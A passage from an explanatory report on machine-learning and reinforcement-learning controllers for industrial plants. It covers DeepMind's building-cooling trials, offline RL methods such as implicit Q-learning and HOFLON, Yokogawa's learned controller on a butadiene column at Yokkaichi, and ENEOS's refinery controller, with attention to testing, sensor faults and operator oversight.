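The usual test measures prediction error on records held back from training, so it cannot reveal this failure. A controller has to compare predictions for different settings. If a model predicts 500 kW with one chiller running and 500 kW with two, its average error may be small, but the controller cannot use the predictions to choose between them.

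The researchers exposed the problem with tests based on expert knowledge. Specialists knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes power. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and confirmed that two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. For the test, they took a recorded moment with two chillers running and changed only the number of chillers in the network's input, from two to one. The predicted power should have changed by roughly the known amount, but in the early models it did not change at all.

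The team collected a few dozen such relationships, generated many tests from them, and combined the results into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They accepted that this sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse.

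Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected power use, although these pumps use a lot of it. So the team dropped the old rules' records, which were about ten times as plentiful, and trained only on data from the AI's own control. Luo and colleagues think the old rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions that the networks could not separate the effects of the two, whereas the AI had tried many combinations. That explanation fits the valve example, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would have required running two versions side by side in changing weather for longer than the trials lasted.

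With this solution, the controller had to run the plant to collect the data it needed to run it well. It gained only about 300 records a day, and the building managers expected it to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks. A poor decision during that period may leave a shopping centre too warm for an afternoon. A chemical plant would need much tighter limits on such experiments, or another source of data.

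The tests can catch a model that has wrongly learned that steam cools a column, but they cannot confirm that an unfamiliar combination of settings is a good idea, because nobody knows what result to expect. An expert's mistaken belief could also lead the team to reject a correct model. A site engineer can still read the tests without understanding the network. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier to run them after every retraining, using relationships the site's operators have chosen.

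The controller's limits also had to reflect what operators knew. The building managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the team discovered when the old control rules produced actions that the AI was not allowed to take. DeepMind's developers, Trane's engineers and the building managers all had to help find and fix these problems. The paper covers two sites and has 36 authors from three companies, so the buildings' own staff could hardly have done this work alone.

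### A learned correction for a bad sensor

The controller also learned to compensate for a sensor error. Each chiller has a sensor for the water leaving it, and another sensor measures the water in the pipe that all the chillers share. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F (about 1 °C) higher than the sensor in the shared pipe. The maximum temperature for the shared pipe was 45 °F, but when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the shared sensor read 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and get 45 °F in the pipe.

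This is a sensible way to save energy if the shared sensor is the accurate one, but the records show only that the sensors disagree, not which is wrong. If the shared sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F and breaks the limit when the display shows 45 °F.

The correction may also hide the fault from people. An operator who sets 45 °F and sees 43 °F has a reason to call a technician. Once the controller has learned to correct for the offset, the temperature in the shared pipe stays exactly at its limit, and the only visible sign of the fault is an odd setpoint on one chiller. The level loop in the earlier example hid a leak in much the same way.

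Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could then cause a new problem. A setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, but a controller that retrains every night on all its past data might take some time to unlearn the offset. If the error is large, the limit on the shared pipe should make the controller hand over to the old rules. The team's plots show the relationship between the two sensors changing abruptly after a recalibration. An alarm on the difference between the sensors, active when one chiller runs alone, would still warn of a sensor fault and let the controller go on saving energy in the meantime.

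### Distribution shift and inflated values

The building controller could correct some of its mistakes because it kept acting and recording the results. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a controller only on stored records, which appeals to plant owners because nobody has to experiment on the plant.

Many such methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting well afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is taken over all actions *a*′ available in *s*′, including any that nobody ever took.

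Suppose five coolant settings are all worth 10 points in the next situation, but operators have used only two of them. The network's estimates for those two are 9.9 and 10.1. It has to extrapolate for the other three, and its estimates are 7, 11 and 14. The formula uses the highest estimate, 14. With *γ* at 0.9, it overvalues the action that led to this situation by 0.9 × (14 − 10) = 3.6 points, and further training carries part of the error back to earlier actions. The finished controller will also choose the overvalued setting. One trial on a live plant would reveal the mistake, but the records contain no trial of that setting.

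Distribution shift is the gap between the situations and actions in the training data and those that the controller meets or tries in use. Its main danger is that the controller's estimates become less reliable. The gap can also widen as the controller runs, because an unusual action leads to an unusual situation, where the estimates are even less reliable.

Researchers have found several ways to limit the damage. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the records. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions during training. It instead uses a figure near the upper end of the values of actions that people or controllers took in similar situations. If those values were 4, 6 and 10, a common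 setting would give about 9.1, compared with an average of 6.7. With either method, the controller may pass over a better action that nobody has tried.

Records are also a poor basis for testing the finished controller. A standard method weights each recorded run by how likely the new controller would have been to take the same actions. But most industrial controllers follow fixed rules. If the old controller always opened a valve to 40 percent in some situation and the new one would open it to 45 percent, any run that includes that situation gets zero weight. The method also assumes that the plant has not changed since the records were made. Bloor and colleagues conclude that the method needs more development before process engineers can rely on it.

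### Simulated start-ups and grade changes

Start-ups and changes of product grade are appealing uses for offline learning because operators often guide them by hand, mistakes produce off-specification material, and many of the operators who do them best are retiring. Researchers at Imperial College London and Shell studied such transitions in two 2025 papers, and all their results come from simulations.

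In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a one-cubic-metre reactor in which a heat-releasing reaction makes a polymer. The controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. During start-up, it must raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the reactor at 350 K (77 °C). The "grade down" task lowers the concentration to 90 kg per cubic metre and raises the temperature to 355 K, and the "grade up" task reverses both changes. The reaction can run away at about 365 K.

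For each task, the researchers generated records from 100 runs of 100 hours, using simple feedback controllers with randomly chosen tuning. They then trained controllers on these records and scored them on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best:

| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the recorded runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
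| Imitation of the recorded actions | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

Imitation did far worse on the grade-up task than the average run it copied. Many of the recorded controllers were slow to raise the polymer concentration, and the imitator learned a smooth, sluggish version of their behaviour. Implicit Q-learning used the rewards to pick out the better actions and came close to the best recorded run in each task.

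The correction adjusts an action after the controller proposes it. A second network predicts how far the reactor will be from its two setpoints, and the program moves the action a small step in the direction that reduces this distance. For example, if the predicted distance rises by 0.2 for each extra degree of coolant temperature, a step size of 5 lowers the coolant temperature by 1 degree. The researchers forced the network to be convex in the actions, so in any given situation the predicted distance has no false minimum where the steps could get stuck.

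An ordinary network without this restriction predicted the cost much more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but its corrections worked less well. Its predictions changed little when the actions changed, and for the coolant they often changed in the opposite direction. Durkin and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on the state of the reactor. The early building models had the same weakness, and the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal it in either case.

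For implicit Q-learning, the correction hardly changed the mean score but raised the worst start-up's score from 72.7 to 81.1, which may matter more in a plant. The paper calls the correction a safety layer, which is generous because the cost function includes only the distance from the setpoints. It has no temperature limit, although the hotter grade runs just 10 degrees below the point where the reaction can run away. The correction also comes from the same records as the controller, so it may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations.

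*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) tries a different safeguard. It fits one model to the total reward that followed each recorded action, which avoids taking a maximum over untried actions during training. A second model, an autoencoder, compresses each recorded combination of situation and action into four numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar combinations much less accurately than familiar ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a combination is.

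At each step, the controller searches for the action with the highest *Q* − *λ*₁*φ* − *λ*₂(Δ*a*)², where *Q* is the action's predicted value, *φ* is its unfamiliarity, Δ*a* is the change from the previous action, and the two *λ*s set the size of the penalties. It would choose an action with a predicted value of 50 and total penalties of 2, which scores 48, over one with a value of 60 and penalties of 15, which scores 45. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, and decisions were half an hour apart.

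In a start-up of the same type of reactor, HOFLON's typical error in polymer concentration was 18.7 kg per cubic metre over the whole run, including the unavoidable climb from zero. The recorded controllers averaged 22.2 and implicit Q-learning 24.2. HOFLON also held the temperature more closely than either. In a simulated paper machine that switched from 64 to 102 grams per square metre paper, HOFLON improved control of ash and moisture but somewhat worsened control of weight.

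Durkin and colleagues also report that HOFLON earned more reward on average than the best recorded run. However, the paper prints the same rewards for two very different processes, both for the recorded controllers and for implicit Q-learning, apparently by mistake, so the tracking errors are safer evidence. The weak result for implicit Q-learning is also odd, because the method scored 98.6 on a very similar start-up in the other paper. The two papers used different rewards, measurements and types of model, and HOFLON's lead may be partly due to comparison with a weaker version of implicit Q-learning.

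The unfamiliarity penalty applies to new actions whether or not they are dangerous. It would discourage a safe improvement that nobody had tried, but would not have discouraged the overfilling at Texas City, which had happened in most earlier start-ups. An inflated value can also outweigh the penalty. Durkin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk from inflated values without removing it.

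The simulated records were also easier to learn from than real ones. They came from feedback controllers, so neither paper shows that a program can learn a retiring operator's skill. The controllers' tuning varied at random from run to run, which gives a model the variation required to separate causes from effects. Real operators vary their actions in response to circumstances, and may be cautious because a pump sounds wrong, for example. They may also leave the hardest start-ups to the most experienced shift, in which case a model could link the best operators with the worst results. HOFLON's tests also used the same range of conditions and the same measurement noise as its training data, with no stuck valves or drifting sensors.

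Neither paper compares its controllers with model predictive control (MPC), although Durkin and colleagues cite polyethylene plants where MPC made grade changes 25 to 50 percent faster. Offline learning is most attractive in the many plants that lack the process model MPC needs. Durkin and colleagues propose that a plant first run the learned controller alongside the existing one and log what it would have done, but they say that deciding when a suggestion is too far off remains an open problem.

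Some work has gone beyond simulation. Bloor and colleagues mention a distillation column and an algae reactor where researchers first trained a controller on records of earlier operation, then let it continue learning through new trials on the real equipment.

### What is missing from the records

Operators rarely log their reasons. An operator may cut the feed because a storage tank is full, a maintenance crew has asked for it, or the last batch was off-specification, but the record shows the same falling flow each time. A model will tend to connect the cut with whatever else was changing at that moment, and it may learn a rule unrelated to the operator's reason.

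When operators respond to something that nobody logs, the records can make their response look like the cause of the problem. Suppose operators reduce the flow whenever they hear a pump rattle, but the rattle isn't logged and some of those pumps fail anyway. In the data, low flow comes shortly before pump failures. A controller trained to avoid failures might keep the flow high, which is the wrong response to a rattling pump. A short menu for operators to record why they intervened would help, but the old records would still lack those reasons.

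Serious faults are rare, so even long records contain few of them. If a fault occurs once in 20 years on average, five years of data have only about a 22 percent chance of including it, and a model can learn very little from a single example. Data cleaning can remove even those few examples. In the building trials, the team found stuck sensors, sudden jumps and impossible values in the records, and dropped the data they could not repair. This left fewer sensor faults in the training data than had occurred in the plant, though it is sensible when the aim is to model normal operation.

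Most possible actions never appear in operating records. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the building controller had about 10 million possible combinations before the limits applied. A month of operation produced about 10,000 records, enough to cover at most about 0.1 percent of those combinations. The records also don't show why a combination is missing. Operators may have avoided it because it once damaged a chiller, or they may never have thought of it.

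An experienced operator may know what an action missing from the records would do. If nobody knows, someone has to try it, and a working plant allows few experiments. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's researchers responded to this limit by building a simulated cooling plant from physical equations and checking it against measurements from a real one. A controller can safely try settings in the simulation that would overheat a real building, but what it learns is only as good as the equations.

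## The butadiene column at Yokkaichi, 2020 to 2026

The learned controller at Yokkaichi was also trained in a simulator before engineers connected it to a working plant. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned it until April 2022, when JSR sold its rubber business to the ENEOS group and the business became ENEOS Materials. Almost all the published evidence comes from the plant's owners or from Yokogawa, which sells the controller.

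### Two valves and conflicting goals

The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature, and the product can go off specification if the liquid level swings. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, explains that the column gets heat from a boiler, which costs money to run, and from the waste heat of other processes, which is cheaper but varies.

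The operators' two goals, keeping the level steady and using as much waste heat as possible, can conflict. If rain cools the column, for example, more vapour condenses and runs back down, raising the level at the bottom. Boiler steam would quickly boil off the excess. Waiting for more waste heat is cheaper, but the level may drift too far. If the operator adds steam and the waste heat then recovers, the column has too much heat and the level falls. The crew faced such choices every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and the results varied with each operator's expertise.

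The plant already used PID control and an MPC that handles several variables together, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, a Japanese government body. In Yokogawa's interview collection *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the two valves with these conventional methods. Yokogawa (2022) gives general reasons: PID copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and MPC with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the feed. For example, an extra tonne of steam may have a different effect on a cold, wet night than on a hot afternoon, but a simple MPC model uses the same gain for both.

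Neither company has published details of the failed attempts, so outsiders cannot judge whether a better MPC would have worked. Yokogawa (2023) compares its algorithm with automatically tuned PID control on an experimental furnace, where the algorithm cut the settling time from about 30 minutes to about 10. But controlling a furnace is a different problem from controlling the column, and the comparison did not include MPC.

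### How the algorithm learns from few trials

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, in 2018. According to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with a Yokogawa consultant, the algorithm grew out of a method for quickly training robots with many moving parts. Its name refers to three ways of learning more from each trial.

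Dynamic policy programming limits how much the policy changes at each update. A policy π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), a robotics paper that uses the same method, defines the value of a situation as

*V*(*s*) = max Σ π(*a*|*s*) [*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − (1/*η*) log(π(*a*|*s*) ÷ π₀(*a*|*s*))]

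The maximum is over new policies π, and the sum is over actions and the situations *s*′ that may follow, weighted by their probability. As before, *r* is the reward and *γ* gives later rewards less weight. The last term, which is new, is a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, π₀. A smaller *η* makes the penalty stronger. The best new policy under this rule multiplies each action's old probability by e^(*ηQ*), where *Q* is the action's estimated value, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

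In this invented example, valve move A is really worth one point more than move B, but each round of trials gives a noisy estimate. With *η* at 0.5, the policy develops as follows:

| Round | Estimated advantage of A | Choice based on the latest estimate alone | Probability of A under the gradual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | B | 27% |
| 2 | +3 | A | 62% |
| 3 | +2 | A | 82% |

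A method that acted only on the latest estimate would switch entirely to B after the first round and might then gather no more data about A. The gradual update still tries A about a quarter of the time, so it can recover. Its policy also depends on the sum of all the estimates, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), which introduced the method, proves a limit on the error of the learned values that depends on the average error over all updates. Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel, so if the simulator overstates the available waste heat, more rounds will not correct the policy.

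The kernel lets the algorithm apply the result of one trial to similar situations. It measures how alike two situations are, for instance as e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between them on a suitable scale. A trial at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.88, and one at a distance of 3 has a weight of 0.01. If engineers instead used a table that divided each of eight measurements into ten ranges, it would have 100 million cells, and a few dozen trials would leave nearly all of them empty.

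Comparing each new situation with every stored one becomes slow as the data grow. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) therefore uses a faster approximation called Fast-food. In a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, this variant learned a stable policy that increased production, without knowledge of the simulator's model.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the choice of action into parts, such as one for each valve. If ten valves each have five possible moves, the algorithm has only 50 moves to learn about instead of almost 10 million combinations. But if it picks each valve's move independently, the moves can conflict. Suppose the column needs either more steam or more waste heat, but not both. If the two valves each open half the time, both will open in a quarter of cases and neither will open in another quarter.

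With only two valves at Yokkaichi, and assuming five moves per valve, factoring would reduce 25 combinations to 10 individual moves. The gradual update and the kernel therefore probably mattered more on this column than factoring, which is most useful for controlling a whole plant.

Yokogawa's vice president writes that the algorithm needs about 30 learning trials. Each trial is a whole practice run, so 30 trials can include thousands of control decisions. Needing few trials still helps, because a detailed simulator can be slow and engineers have to retrain any controller they reject. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, says the small number of trials made development more efficient.

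The figure of 30 also leaves out much of the work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which uses the same simulated vinyl acetate process, says that much of the time spent setting up such algorithms goes into tuning their parameters by trial and error. The Yokogawa consultant puts a typical deployment at one to two years. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), a trade article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, gives seven to eight months for conventional advanced process control and calls that lengthy. If both figures are right, learning from few trials has not made the whole project faster.

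### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from METI, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The pandemic kept the two teams apart, so they met online every week and exchanged data. Yokogawa's staff commented on the plant's data daily. The teams first met in person at the final debriefing.

Yokogawa built the simulator with software from a subsidiary. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement says the plant model came from design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. Both are probably right, since engineers commonly build a simulator from a plant's design and then adjust it until it matches the measurements.

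The algorithm also needed a reward that defined success. Matsubara calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning and says that it should incorporate knowledge of process control. The companies have not published the reward they used, but a simple invented one shows how it can change which action is better. Suppose the controller loses one point for each squared percentage point of level error and *w* points for each tonne of steam. One action uses 10 tonnes and leaves the level 1 percentage point off target, so it loses 1 + 10*w* points. Another uses 8 tonnes and leaves the level 4 percentage points off, so it loses 16 + 8*w* points. The second action is better if *w* is above 7.5. An operator who thinks the controller lets the level move too much may really be objecting to the value of *w*, which does not appear on any ordinary display.

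The team then tested the trained controller on a year of real plant data to check whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This test could reveal strange recommendations, but not what would have happened if the plant had followed them. When the team tested the controller on live data, they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global, the team trained the controller further if engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

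Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), an interview with another Yokogawa vice president, adds that the companies checked the model against guidelines on AI reliability from METI, Japan's industry ministry. The check was not independent, because a manager from each company had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

The controller then ran in advisory mode for about six months. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators saw roughly 17,500 of them. The companies have not published how many the operators rejected or why. The number of rejections would have given some idea of how carefully operators checked the advice, and the rejected recommendations could have shown engineers where the controller's choices differed most from the operators'.

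The project also needed the staff's support. In METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of subsidised projects, Yokogawa and JSR recommend addressing workers' concerns one by one, including the fear that a new way of working will harm product quality. The two companies held workshops for everyone involved. JSR evaluated the controller's safety from the plant's side, and the companies agreed in advance how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

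Direct control began on 17 January 2022. Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

### What the companies measured

The first run lasted 35 days (840 hours), until the plant's planned annual maintenance. The companies report no manual takeover and no off-spec product. The run met their preset target of at least 30 days.

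According to Yokogawa's vice president, the column had already made on-spec product most of the time under manual control, apart from occasional brief upsets, and quality during the trial equalled the average in normal operation. The trial therefore shows only that the controller could match the operators for five weeks in winter, though that is still a considerable achievement for a task that had resisted automation.

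The trial resumed after the maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, through outdoor temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. This is much better evidence that the controller can handle different weather.

The companies also report 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. The consultant says the customer calculated this saving, so it is not simply a supplier's estimate. But the baseline is unclear. In a footnote to its March 2023 announcement, Yokogawa gives the saving as a share of the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", whereas Donepudi and colleagues give it as a share of the column's steam consumption. If maintaining the level took half the column's steam, for example, a 40 percent saving there would be 20 percent of the total.

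The companies have not published the tonnes of steam or the period used for comparison. Nor have they published any correction for weather, feed rate or waste heat supply. If neighbouring units supplied more waste heat in 2022, steam use could have fallen under manual control too. A large saving is plausible, because a cautious operator may use extra steam as a margin against upsets. But the evidence is weaker than in the building trials with Trane, where the learned controller and the old rules ran on alternate days.

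It is also unclear how well a single model coped with changes to the plant. According to the March 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after modifications during the maintenance shutdown, and Matsubara treats this as a sign of robustness. But in Yokogawa's interviews, the staff describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. The old version may have restarted successfully and soon been replaced, or "the same model" may refer loosely to both versions. If the old version ran only briefly on the modified plant, there is much less evidence that it was robust.

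By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, which is a good sign because many advanced controllers fall out of use sooner. But it is also Yokogawa's showcase, and probably gets more attention than an ordinary customer's controller would.

The ENEOS Materials manager quoted by Control Global says there were no model-related problems in that time. That statement does not cover failed sensors, sticking valves or lost connections. The companies have not published the share of hours the controller was on or how often operators switched it off.

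Expansion has been slow. In a 2024 progress report to a government-industry safety council, *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告*, ENEOS Materials said it had started a second AI control project and was preparing the training data. Control Global's 2026 account describes results only from the original column.

### Phone calls during the trial

One member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35-day run to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. He says operators now feel comfortable with it.

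These calls are some of the most useful evidence about the deployment because they show that, after about six months in advisory mode, some operators still could not tell whether the controller's actions were sensible. Perhaps the callers had seen little of the advisory phase, or perhaps an unusual action is more worrying when nobody has to approve it. In either case, the engineers did not pass on enough of what they learned in their review to everyone on shift. An engineer who can study a graph for an afternoon may find an explanation that an operator cannot find in a few minutes.

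The calls also suggest that operators were unsure of their authority. They had a reason to hesitate, because the trial needed 30 unbroken days to succeed and stopping the AI would have ended it. Asking first does little harm if the level is drifting slowly, but it could waste time in an upset. A plant can avoid this by telling operators that they may switch the controller off without permission and that doing so won't count as a failure.

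One explanation from the staff for the unfamiliar moves is that the controller can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. When an operator replaces some steam with waste heat, opening the waste-heat valve first adds too much heat and lowers the level, while cutting the steam first raises the level. A controller that does both together can keep the heat nearly constant, but someone watching only one valve may think the move is a mistake.

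The staff also say that people can gain know-how by watching such moves, and Google's operators said much the same about cooling. But the Yokkaichi staff give no example of a lesson they learned. Operators may have become comfortable with the controller because they learned a rule they could use themselves or because they got used to being surprised, and it is hard to tell which.

Yokogawa's vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that after the AI took over, the operator "did not need to do anything". But the plant staff say the controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and that narrowing this to about 2 percent would further reduce the operators' workload. So the column still required some of their attention.

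### Who revises the controller

For the version that started in April 2022, ENEOS Materials analysed the data, and Yokogawa used those analyses and information on how the controller had behaved to modify the model. This arrangement is better than the one at the cement plants whose staff saw little more than an on/off switch, because plant staff who knew the column helped decide what to change.

The supplier, Yokogawa, still did the modification. It built and maintained the AI system in the first trial. Donepudi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for the current product. The customer's site sends two years of process history to a Yokogawa office, which generates a simulator, trains the controller and sends it back with a report. An engineer at the site can compare the controller's actions with the level and the steam flow, but would need access to the simulator, the reward and the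 training to find out which of them caused a bad action.

The Yokkaichi staff say they are helping to build a new model, so they may have more of this access than other customers. If the new version fails, they plan to return to the current one, which one of them describes as 100 percent reliable. Keeping the older version also helps with diagnosis, because if both versions behave oddly on the same day, the cause is more likely to be the plant or its instruments.

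Diagnosis also requires records of what people did. ENEOS Materials told the safety council in 2024 that it wanted to combine its shift logs, patrol records, operating data and maintenance history, which were kept in several systems. Until it does, an engineer diagnosing a change in the level may have to search one system for the valve positions and another for the repair that explains them. In January 2024 the company set up a digital department with staff from manufacturing, research and IT, which may reduce its dependence on the supplier.

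### When a fault occurs

The team designed the controller to handle weather and feed changes, so four years of good control through them reveal little about how it would respond to a broken instrument. Yokogawa says the AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but has not published a test of the controller with a false level reading or a stuck valve.

A level transmitter stuck at the target level would be an especially difficult fault. The controller would receive a reading that matched its target, so it might reduce the steam to save energy. If the true level then rose, the reading would not change, and each action could still be within the fixed limits. Protection would depend on whether the interlocks had a separate level sensor, as HSE recommends. The companies confirm that the interlocks remained active but do not describe their sensors.

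Conditions far from everything in the training data should be easier to detect, because their kernel similarity to that data is close to zero, and engineers could use that as a warning. In its 2021 summary, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries lists such a warning as a requirement for a separate ENEOS controller, the kind later used at the Kawasaki refinery. For the Yokkaichi controller, it lists only limits on output and a minimum accuracy. Yokogawa may have added a warning since then, but it has not said so.

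A staff member says the plant can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation if anything goes wrong. For these two valves, normal operation means an operator adjusts them by hand. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators have had little reason to practise since January 2022, whereas Google's fallback is a set of automatic rules.

The controller makes 96 adjustments a day, so in four years it has taken over roughly 140,000 from the operators, minus those missed while it was off. Operators who ran the column before 2022 may remember how it responds, though they have probably lost some of their timing. Those who joined later may never have controlled it for a full shift. The companies have not said how new operators learn the column, whether they practise on the simulator used to train the AI, or whether anyone has tested how long they can hold the level by hand.

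Kansai Electric Power, another company in METI's casebook, was worried about the same kind of loss at its power stations, so its new manuals include notes explaining the key points of a job alongside the steps. Operators can't learn the timing of an action from such notes, even if the notes preserve the reasons for it. ENEOS Materials could teach timing by running the column manually for a few days each season, with an experienced operator beside a new one. Comparing steam use on those days with similar days under the AI would also give a much better estimate of the steam saved.

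## The Kawasaki refinery and other controllers trained on plant history, 2018 to 2026

ENEOS Corporation, the oil refiner in the same group, has developed a learned controller at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. This project is easily confused with the one at Yokkaichi because both began with butadiene, both received METI subsidies, and both plants now belong to ENEOS companies. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries listed them as separate cases in 2021, when JSR still owned the Yokkaichi plant. ENEOS and Preferred Networks trained the Kawasaki controller mainly on plant history, and it moves up to 13 valves, while the Yokkaichi controller was trained in a simulator and moves two.

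### From a two-day trial to a crude oil unit

The controller first ran a butadiene extraction unit for two consecutive days, as Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced. Continuous use on that unit began in January 2023, according to *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (Preferred Networks, 2023). A year later the companies extended the system to an atmospheric distillation unit, which processes crude oil. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) gives the size of that version:

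| | Butadiene trial, 2021 | Butadiene unit, from January 2023 | Crude oil unit, from January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Not stated | 363 | 930 |
| Key factors, such as temperatures and product properties | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Valves moved | 12 | 9 | 13 |

The butadiene controller that went into continuous use moved three fewer valves than the trial version and covered about half as many key factors. The companies don't explain the difference. They may have left the more troublesome valves to operators or counted differently.

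The "world's first" claim in the 2024 title comes from the consulting firm Globe-ing and depends on what counts as AI. Refineries have automated crude oil columns for decades, and the MPC in the 2008 Matrikon article adjusted 40 variables. ENEOS and Preferred Networks say that their system is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but they don't quantify the improvement or compare the system with MPC.

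### Why changing crude oils is hard

A crude oil unit heats the oil and separates it by boiling range into naphtha, kerosene, diesel and heavier products. Each crude contains these in different proportions, so many valves need different settings when the refinery switches crudes.

In this invented example, the unit processes 800 cubic metres of crude oil an hour. The old crude is 20 percent kerosene, so the column can produce 160 cubic metres of kerosene an hour. The new crude is 15 percent kerosene, which is enough for only 120. If the kerosene flow stays at 160 after the switch, heavier liquid makes up the difference and may spoil the kerosene. If an operator cuts the flow to 120 before the new crude arrives, 40 cubic metres of good kerosene an hour goes into the diesel, which usually sells for less.

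In between, the two crudes mix in the pipes and the column. When the mixture is half and half, the right flow is 140. Ordinary flow and temperature sensors do not measure the proportions, so the operator must estimate them from changes in the column and from product analyses that arrive late.

Heat recovery makes the switch even harder. The hot products leaving the column warm the incoming crude, so a crude that yields less of the heavy, hot residue returns less heat to the feed. The furnace then has to burn more fuel while all the product flows are changing.

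Plant records also contain few examples of each kind of crude switch. A refinery that uses ten crudes has 90 possible switches from one crude to another. If it switches every four days, it makes about 91 switches a year, or roughly one of each kind. A model can learn faster if it relies on properties that crudes share, such as how much boils off at each temperature, but a crude unlike any in the records would still be outside its training data.

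Preferred Networks reports that the controller keeps the unit stable during switches between crudes and shows a graph as evidence. The company does not say how many switches there were, how much the crudes differed or how often operators had to take over.

### What the controller learned from and how it might fail

Little technical detail is public. *Petrochemical Plant Operation with Autonomous AI Control*, the abstract of a 2024 conference talk by Ito, an ENEOS engineer, announces the crude oil unit but does not describe the model. According to the 2021 announcement, the system predicts future sensor values and the valve operations required, using past data on how the two are related, supplemented by simulated data.

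This description fits either a controller that imitates the operators' valve moves or one that optimises over a model fitted to the records. In slides for a council at METI, ENEOS set the goal of surpassing veteran operators. That suggests optimisation, since a pure imitator can improve on a good operator only by being more consistent. Records made under good control can make a valve's effect hard to see, but the simulated data may help by including moves that operators never made.

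ENEOS (2021) illustrates the method with a graph of a product property. The system predicts that the property will exceed its upper limit if nobody acts, and moves a valve in time to prevent this. The prediction is difficult to check because nobody can see what would have happened if the valve had not moved. Past records are of limited help because operators usually acted too. Engineers could test such predictions by leaving the valve alone when a small deviation would be harmless.

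If each of the 930 sensors failed once in 20 years on average, one would fail about every eight days, so the controller has to cope with false readings as part of normal operation. The companies' announcements describe no test with a faulty sensor. They also do not explain how the system hands control back to operators, how much warning operators get, or whether the running version has the alert for unfamiliar conditions that the Liaison Council listed as a requirement.

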